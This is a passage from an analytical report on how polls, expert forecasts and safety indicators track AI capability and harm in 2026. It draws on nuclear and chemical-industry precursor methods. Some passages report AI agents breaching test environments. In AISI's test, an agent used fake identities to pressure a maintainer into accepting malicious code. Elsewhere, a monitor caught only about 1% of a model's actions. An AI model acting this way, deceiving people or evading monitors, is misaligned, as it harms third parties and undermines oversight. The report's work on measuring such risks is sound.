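3. connect it with some kind of harm
4. rate that harm as likely or severe
5. rank it above other problems

Public attention to AI did not noticeably increase after one advance in AI capability in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey of about 1,300 American adults, the first in February and March 2026 and the second, with mostly the same people, in June and July. Between the rounds, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second.

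People who follow AI often doubt its abilities. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 34% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at creating software, 24% thought it was worse and 23% were unsure. Public opinion is slowly catching up with AI's abilities. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share who think AI drives a car worse than a person fell by seven percentage points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as people, not better.

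Seeing AI's abilities up close does not necessarily make people more worried. In Annenberg's summer round, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. People who already like AI probably use it more, so this gap does not show that using AI reassures them. But MarketingProfs reports that in a late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of Americans overall.

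People often associate harm from AI with job losses. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone can therefore believe that AI has become more capable, and worry about it, without thinking that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

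The largest drop comes at the last step, between expecting AI to cause catastrophe and treating it as a leading issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed on June 3, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to rank AI in their top two (roughly 7%, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else).

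That could mean that many of them do not hold the belief firmly, expect extinction far in the future, or see nothing a politician could do about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

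### Public worry and the capability index

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. But Pew, Gallup and YouGov have each repeated a question often enough that the answers can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
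| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | n/a | n/a | 40% | n/a | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | n/a | n/a | 46% (April) | 36% (November–December) | 43% (June) | 45% (March–April) |
| Best score on the capability index | n/a | n/a | About 126 | n/a | About 150 | About 162 (June) |

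Pew's figure rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has since stayed within a two-point range, while the capability index rose by about 36. But Pew asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, not about catastrophe, so the answers combine worries about jobs, privacy, education and much else. The 2026 interviews ended on June 28, so they cannot show any reaction to the July breaches.

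The 2023 jump came soon after many people first used a chatbot. Pew's 2022 interviews took place in mid-December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its 2023 interviews the following summer. In between, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed public statements calling for a pause in AI development and warning of extinction. Any of these could have raised concern, but they all happened within about six months, so the timing cannot show which did.

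Concern about AI also moved in opposite directions by age, even though Pew's total held steady. Among adults under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so a general rise in capability can't explain the difference by itself. Expectations about jobs may explain part of it. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce employment rose 12 points in two years, compared with 3 points among people aged 50 to 64.

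YouGov's question is closer to catastrophic risk. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% of 20,810 adults surveyed in April 2023 were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and 27% were somewhat concerned. The combined share was 43% that November and fell to a low of 36% a year later. YouGov (2025) then found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and it reached 45% in spring 2026.

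Concern about extinction fell by ten points in 20 months and then mostly recovered, while AI capability kept rising. The later polls have margins of error of about four points, so the changes from one poll to the next may be due to chance, but the overall fall and recovery are too large to be. Gallup's figures follow a similar pattern. Something other than the level of capability must have changed people's answers, perhaps the amount and tone of news coverage.

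Capability may still affect public worry despite these results. Someone who expected rapid progress in 2023 has no reason to become more worried when it arrives. People may also have seen AI become both more useful and more powerful, and the two impressions could cancel out. But the figures do show that public worry does not increase with every rise in the index.

### How wording changes the numbers

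Polls in 2026 produced very different estimates of how many Americans fear extinction.

| Poll | When | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | Published in October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| YouGov | March–April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
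| Politico | September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The October figure comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks Politico's 63% down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Counting only the first two answers would have given a headline figure of 37%.

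*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with than YouGov's statement that AI will end the human race. YouGov's figure was 45% in spring, and Quinnipiac's was 73% in September. Much or all of this apparent 28-point rise over the summer of the breaches could come from the difference between the questions.

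"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it at 30% may be resigned to it. To track perceived risk, pollsters would have to ask separately how likely people think extinction is and how much it worries them.

### Experts moved their dates more than their estimates of extinction

AI researchers follow capability more closely than the public does, so their estimates of danger might track capability better. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 researchers and kept almost all the questions from the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys. It took place fourteen months after the 2022 survey, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two.

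The survey has separate questions about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do every occupation. Another question is about the probability that advanced AI's long-run effect will be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
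|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The expected dates moved 13 and 48 years closer. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, as it had been in 2016, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers who saw AI progress faster than they had expected concluded that powerful AI would arrive sooner, but not that it was more likely to lead to disaster.

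This can be consistent, because a researcher may think the danger depends on whether people learn to control advanced AI, not on when it arrives. But an earlier date leaves less time to learn, so one might expect estimates of the danger to rise at least a little. The median may not show a small rise, because many people answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. The two surveys also drew on different groups. The 2022 survey recruited about 700 authors from two conferences, while the 2023 survey recruited from six venues.

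Wording affected these answers more than a year of progress did. Respondents asked about extinction or permanent loss of power from AI of any kind gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The specific description probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that many researchers have no settled estimate for new evidence to change.

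### Which evidence forecasters say would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has asked people in advance how a particular result would change their estimates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

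One dangerous-capability result would therefore multiply the experts' estimate by five. This is a much stronger response than any in the AI Impacts surveys, probably because the question named a specific skill and a specific harm. The link between a virology test and harm is obvious, whereas readers have to work out which harms a rise in general capability affects.

When the experts assumed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models, their median estimate fell back to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. So they did not treat the score alone as a measure of danger.

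Most of the experts did not expect an AI model to reach that level before 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the experts should have raised their estimates within months of answering. But they had told FRI how they expected to react, and people often predict their own reactions badly. They also had good reason to react less strongly after Hong's laboratory trial, where AI did not help more novices finish the core tasks.

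FRI's earlier *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) looked for evidence that could bring opposing camps together. Among its 22 participants, the concerned group gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. The two groups searched together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

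One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. Weeks of discussion did not bring the groups much closer either.

A rule of probability helps explain why evidence moves such people so little. If C is a catastrophe and E is a positive finding by the evaluators, then a consistent forecaster's current estimate must satisfy:

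P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

A person's current estimate of how dangerous AI is is already an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result. A fully expected result therefore cannot change the estimate, but a surprising one can change it a lot. The two invented forecasters below both follow this rule.

| | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
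| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of a positive finding by 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| Estimate after a positive finding | 0.6% | 22% |
| Estimate after no such finding | 0.07% | 12% |

A finding of danger makes the skeptic five times as worried, but it also widens the gap between the skeptic and the concerned forecaster, from about 20 points to more than 21. If no danger were found, the gap would shrink to about 12 points, because that result would surprise the concerned forecaster. Reports of danger can therefore make both sides more worried without making them agree.

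The same reasoning applies to capability curves. METR's time horizon and the capability index have risen along fairly regular trends, so another result on trend should barely change the judgment of anyone who already expected the trend to continue. A result that departs from the trend, or an event that few people expected, should change it more.

FRI's two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon severe harm could come, which may be why no single test result by 2030 would settle it.

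### Dread, memory and near misses

Psychologists studied how people judge dangers long before modern AI. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, account for much of the variation in how laypeople rate hazards. People dread hazards that feel uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the laypeople's did.

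Slovic also explains why some accidents have effects far beyond their direct damage. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and much stronger opposition to nuclear power. People treated it as a signal that experts did not have the technology under control. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and attacks another company, people could treat that as a similar signal, even if the attack does little damage.

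AI has most of the qualities on Slovic's lists, but dread alone doesn't explain the polls, because if it did, extinction would be the top concern. In YouGov's spring survey, only 18% of Americans were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about job losses.

The availability heuristic fits this ranking better. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people have seen or read about a deepfake, but they have no example of human extinction to recall. The October ABC poll shows a similar pattern. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which had been in the news since July, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. But the poll has no earlier figure for comparison, and hacking is more likely than extinction,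 so the ranking could also reflect sound judgment.

Local effects can raise opposition to data centers even when opinions about AI in general stay the same. Between Annenberg's two survey rounds, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. A data center is visible, its neighbors did not choose it, and they bear burdens that other people do not.

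Social amplification describes how news of a danger spreads. Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988 that scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners make a danger seem larger or smaller when they pass on reports of it. The public responds to these reports, and its response can affect companies and laws. Britain may offer an example. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported that the share of people who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction suddenly rose by ten points after six years of tracking. YouGov linked the rise to the spread of ChatGPT and to senior researchers' warnings about extinction.

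A close call can also reassure people. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked volunteers to judge a manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but volunteers rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, people who learned of earlier near misses took more risk than people who did not.

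In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people relax when a near miss looks like a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful when it looks like one that almost happened. A reader who learned that a software maintainer had rejected an agent's malicious code in July could conclude that existing defenses work, or that only one person's caution prevented harm. How a company or newspaper describes a breach could therefore affect perceived risk as much as the technical facts do.

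### Summer 2026 as a test

The breaches disclosed from mid-July are a rare chance to test whether events move opinion more than capability does. Ideally, pollsters would have asked the same people about catastrophic risk just before the first disclosure and again within a few weeks of it, but no published poll appears to have done this.

Annenberg, which surveyed a stable panel, came closest, but its summer interviews ended on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Those answers are a good baseline for a third round, although the questions are about AI's general impact, not catastrophe.

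Several other polls straddle the breaches or come soon after them.

| Poll | Before the breaches | After the breaches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% in March | 53% in September | Not about catastrophe |
| Reuters and Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | No more than 39% from March | 36% in August, 39% in September | Small change |
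| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September | More than three years apart |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September | More than three years apart |

Quinnipiac describes its September figure as little changed from March, when it was 55%, according to *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората* on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. There is no published March figure to compare with the 73% who worry about human survival. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Even after a summer of news about agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents.

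The Reuters result comes from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. September's 39% was the highest since polling on the question began in March, but the three-point rise from August could easily be chance, since each poll had only about 1,300 people. The August poll also came after the first breaches became public, so the rise cannot measure the initial reaction to them.

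The clearest change is a growing political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, but by September liberals' concern had risen by 19 points while conservatives' had barely moved. An earlier US study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that demographic factors accounted for only 8% of the variation between people.

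YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by late September, 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both groups heard about the same models and breaches, so the widening gap suggests that people's judgments also depend on whom they trust. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. However, the gap could have opened before the summer, and people's political labels change over three years.

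### Why a rise after the breaches would not show their effect

Even a large rise between spring and autumn would be hard to interpret, because the September polls followed other AI news as well as the breaches. That month an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of leading AI companies then called for slower development, and the Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news about those calls. Politico interviewed its respondents during this coverage. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll conducted days later, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

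Concern was already rising before the breaches. YouGov's total for concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 45% a year later, or about two-thirds of a point a month. At that rate, it would have reached 48% or 49% by September without the breaches, so a pollster who found 49% then might wrongly credit them with a four-point rise. With about 1,100 people in each poll, chance alone could also produce a five-point difference.

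Randomized experiments could separate the causes. Researchers could show one group a short account of a breach, another a chart of rising capability and a third an unrelated article, then ask all three how likely they think a catastrophe is. With concern near 45%, researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group to detect a five-percentage-point difference between two groups. This would measure the immediate effect of reading about a breach, and researchers would have to ask again weeks later to learn whether it lasted.

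### What companies, employees and governments did

Actions can be more convincing evidence of perceived risk than survey answers, because they require effort or money. After the breaches, Anthropic searched far more of its past records, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside researchers access to their systems. Both companies' capability scores had been rising steeply before the summer, but neither company had announced a search or access on this scale. The order of events suggests that specific failures prompted these steps, though the companies may also have wanted to limit legal trouble and reassure customers.

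Public statements are weaker evidence. According to Blaze Media, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. The breaches may have influenced the employees, but on this account the warnings were the immediate cause of Amodei's call. A leading company can also benefit from a slowdown that holds back its competitors. The researcher's resignation makes it more credible that his belief was sincere, but it does not show how many of his colleagues shared it.

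Politicians responded to the same events in opposite ways. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September forum in Washington where Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both supported stronger controls. Sanders had proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, which Trump rejected because he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. Trump later met technology executives who signed an agreement to police themselves. In November, California sued OpenAI over the breaches.

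These responses can't be ranked by how dangerous people think AI is. Trump could believe that AI is dangerous and still think that falling behind China is worse. In the CBS poll, most Americans worried about AI harming people and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Most preferred to slow AI down, and few wanted to stop it completely. Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

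Support for slower development may not affect elections, because people can favor a policy without caring much about it. The most useful question to repeat would be The Argument's, which asked voters for their top two issues. If the share naming AI is still near 6% after the breaches and the warnings, events have not yet made AI a priority for most voters, even if many tell pollsters that they fear extinction.

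## Reading capability and harm records together

Companies and governments have to decide how to treat new AI models before public opinion settles. They can consult records of capability and harm, but the two often support different conclusions about how dangerous a model is. During 2026 the best models went from never finishing a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network to finishing every attempt on a much harder one. Yet the FBI's first annual figures on AI-related crime, which cover 2025, contain no reported ransomware losses.

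### The dispute over which record should lead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for judging AI by its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when developers improve it. Deployment is slow because companies must build products and change how they work, and regulated fields such as medicine require proof of safety. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

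They also doubt that tests predict what happens in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

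Others want evidence of harm before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several such calls. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to current rules until they understood how much risk AI adds over existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

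Waiting for evidence of harm is risky because that evidence arrives late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to study. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Companies can also use demands for more proof to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did for years.

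Narayanan and Kapoor reply that one of the most extreme risks, that of advanced AI catastrophically defying its developers, may in truth be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements settled the question. But astronomers could track the asteroid for years before any impact, whereas the most informative observation about AI might be the disaster itself.

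The argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which makes the argument, acknowledges this. For misuse, its case depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The 2026 breaches are another difficulty for the argument, because most known cases happened during testing or training, before any customer was involved.

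The two sides agree that governments should collect more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting requirements and monitoring of how people use AI. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including registering powerful models and protecting whistleblowers. They distinguish these rules, which cover how developers work, from limits on what developers may do with their systems. They argue that uncertainty can justify postponing the limits but strengthens the case for rules that produce information.

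A rise in dangerous capability is enough reason to require more testing, logging and reporting, which impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. A ban on releasing a model is a much greater burden, so it needs evidence that the model makes people more able to cause harm, that its safeguards are weak, or that the possible harm is too severe to risk. In 2025, several developers took a middle course and released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hong's laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices, but it was too small to show that the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

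### What an empty record proves

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, no AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe, such as a single event that kills thousands of people. How reassuring this is depends on how frequent such events would have to be for four years without one to be surprising.

If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is:

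P(none) = e^(−λt)

With t = 4, this chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.75. Four years without an event therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year.

| True rate | Chance of no catastrophe in four years |
|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 96% |
| One every 20 years | 82% |
| One every 10 years | 67% |
| One every 2 years | 14% |
| Three every 4 years | 5% |

One catastrophe every ten years would be intolerable, but at that rate a four-year record would still show none about two times out of three. If someone thinks rates of one per decade and one per century are equally likely, four years without a catastrophe should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 41%. Ruling out a rate of one per century at 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

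Assuming a constant rate is also generous for a technology that changes every few months. If the rate had doubled each year, most of the danger would fall in the latest year, and the record would rule out only current rates above about 1.6 a year.

Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. At the same confidence, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight. The shuttle program eventually lost two of 135 flights, or 1.5%, and at that rate the chance of nine safe flights in a row is 87%. Engineers had better evidence than the count of losses, because they had found heat damage to the rocket boosters' seals after earlier flights, and a failed seal destroyed Challenger.

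Drawing on industrial accidents, Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argues that the rate of harmful events is a good measure of safety when they are frequent, but that when they are rare, safety managers have to count something that happens earlier and more often. The choice also depends on scale, since a whole industry may have enough deaths for a meaningful yearly rate while a single plant goes years without a death. By this rule, fraud losses can be used to measure AI-enabled fraud, but deaths from AI-enabled pandemics cannot be used to measure biological risk.

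### How the chemical industry pairs its indicators

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP had been tracking injuries that kept employees off work, which come mostly from falls, vehicles and other everyday hazards. The refinery had numerous fires and several hundred leaks in the previous year, and these were much more closely related to the risk of an explosion. Hopkins notes that no airline would judge its flight safety by how often its staff get hurt at work.

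AI incident counts can be misread in the same way. Deepfakes, scams and faulty moderation make up much of the record, and a fall in any of them would be weak evidence that agents had become less likely to attack computer networks. In industrial safety, the "accident triangle" is the theory that minor accidents indicate the risk of major ones. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, a paper for a US hearing on the subject, calls the theory largely discredited for managing fatal accidents.

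Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends two indicators for each important safeguard, which its *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) calls "dual assurance". A leading indicator comes from routine checks that the safeguard works, and a lagging indicator comes from events in which it failed. Failures that hurt no one also count, because whether a fault leads to a minor problem or a disaster often depends on chance.

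A company could apply this to software that monitors AI agents. The leading indicator would be the share of planted attacks that the monitor catches in monthly tests. The lagging indicator would be the number of real unauthorized actions that the monitor missed and staff later found in the logs. If the monitor catches 95% of planted attacks but keeps missing real ones, the planted attacks are too easy or too unlike real attacks. Anthropic found a weakness of this kind when it replayed the Mythos 5 breach and one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions.

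Hopkins admires the British guide but finds that it uses "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. Its examples mix three measurements: whether staff did the checks on time, how often equipment failed the checks, and how often equipment failed in use. Staff can complete every check on schedule and still find that much of the equipment doesn't work. Likewise, the number of safety tests an AI developer has run is a poor substitute for the results.

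The American Petroleum Institute, a US trade association, sorts indicators into four tiers by how close they are to disaster. The AI examples in the table are suggestions, not part of its standard.

| Tier | In a refinery | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with serious consequences | An agent or a criminal using AI causes major damage |
| 2 | A smaller release | An agent breaks into an outside system and does limited damage |
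| 3 | A demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor stops an agent during an attempted break-in |
| 4 | Routine safety work, such as inspections done on time | The developer reviews a set share of agent logs each week |

Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events as rates per hour worked, so outsiders can compare one company with another. Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are mainly for a company's own use, because plants differ too much in equipment and procedures for a fair comparison. AI developers' monitors differ at least as much. One company's count of blocked actions could be ten times another's because its monitor is more sensitive.

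IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that neither lagging indicators, which describe past events, nor leading indicators, which give managers a chance to act, predict the future.

### Near misses with a probability attached

A count of near misses gives a trivial fault the same weight as a narrow escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which it has run since 1979. For each serious fault at a reactor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to fail.

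They start from a model of the plant that lists the safeguards between a fault and an accident, with a failure probability for each. They mark the equipment that failed as unavailable and calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other generator has a 5% chance of failing, and the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time:

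P(core damage given the event) = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The event counts as 1/200 of an accident. The commission calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, down to a thin steel lining. Nobody was hurt, but analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

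Adding up such probabilities gives a rough measure of accumulated danger even when no accident happens. Forty near misses that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident add up to 0.004 expected accidents. Five that each had a 1 in 100 chance add up to 0.05, more than twelve times as much.

### What carries over to AI

The same calculation is possible for AI, but its inputs would be much weaker. In AISI's July test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the maintainer refused. An analyst would have to estimate the chance that a maintainer accepts such code, the chance that users install it before anyone notices, and the chance that severe damage follows. With invented values of 10%, 30% and 5%, the result is about 1 in 670. If each value could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000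 to 1 in 25.

Nuclear analysts know how often pumps and generators fail because operators have tested them for decades. AI safeguards change with each release, so they don't build up a comparable record. Unlike a generator, an AI agent can also work against its safeguards, as the agent in AISI's test did when it used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. In such cases, multiplying ordinary failure rates understates the danger. Copies of one model may also fail in the same way at once.

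A simpler version would still help. Investigators could record how many independent safeguards remained when each near miss ended, and whether a person, a program or luck stopped it. A near miss is much less alarming when a routine filter blocks the agent and two more barriers remain than when a volunteer happens to notice the agent.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined which warning rules from other fields work for AI. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an event needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. They judged that five cases called for escalation and two for an alert, and discarded the other three. The method worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Ten cases are also too few to estimate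 an error rate.

Under their criteria, a few events call for escalation before anyone confirms harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any smallpox case. California's SB 53 often requires confirmed harm. It counts theft of weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, but a developer that discovers a theft usually can't see what the thief does next.

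Some harms don't occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users will always show these signs, so an alarm set off by any case would never stop. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from banks, which track fraud against a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people, which a count of individual incidents could miss. The figure would not show whether ChatGPT caused the problem, though, because some people are already ill when they start using it.

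### A specimen panel

Five data series would cover most of the chain from capability to harm, and the table gives one possible choice for each. Only those in the first and last rows are published regularly.

| What it tracks | Series and unit | Denominator | Publisher | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Best score on the ECI, in points | None | Epoch AI | A point may not mean the same improvement at every level |
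| Dangerous capability | Complete attacks on a fixed simulated network, safeguards off, in % | Runs with the same budget | AISI | The best models soon finish every run |
| Propensity | Harmful actions nobody requested, in % of runs | Runs in which the agent had the chance | AISI or another outside evaluator | Models may recognize the test |
| Misuse | Estimated abusive accounts, corrected with planted accounts | Million users | Developers, with outside checks | Testers cannot imitate unknown kinds of misuse |
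| Harm | Severe incidents per year | None yet; hours of use would be best | MIT AI Risk Initiative | News coverage decides which events enter |

The harm row could start from the severity ratings in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). A language model assigns these ratings, so people would need to check every severe case before it entered the panel, and there would be few enough cases for them to do so. Where a field has a better record, such as fraud losses or collisions per mile, that record should replace the general count.

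For the general-capability row, the ECI is better than METR's time horizon because it does not share its 16-hour ceiling. The dangerous-capability row should show both complete attacks and the average share of steps completed. Whenever evaluators replaced a test, they would have to run the old and new tests together for at least one round.

The panel lacks a measure of defense. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to track the balance between attackers and defenders in each field instead of offensive skill alone. A sixth row for cybersecurity could compare the typical time companies take to fix a published flaw with the time attackers take to exploit it. If AI cuts the time to fix a flaw from 30 days to 5 and the time to exploit it from 10 days to 5, attackers lose their 20-day head start even though they have become faster.

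Each row also needs a rule, written in advance, for what a change would trigger, because otherwise people can explain away any result. HSE advises companies to set a tolerance for each leading indicator and to follow up whenever a result falls outside it. For the propensity row, a developer might promise to keep an agent off the internet if it takes harmful actions in more than 1% of runs.

### Capability rises but harm stays flat

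AI-enabled cyberattacks come closest to this pattern, and at least six explanations could account for it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
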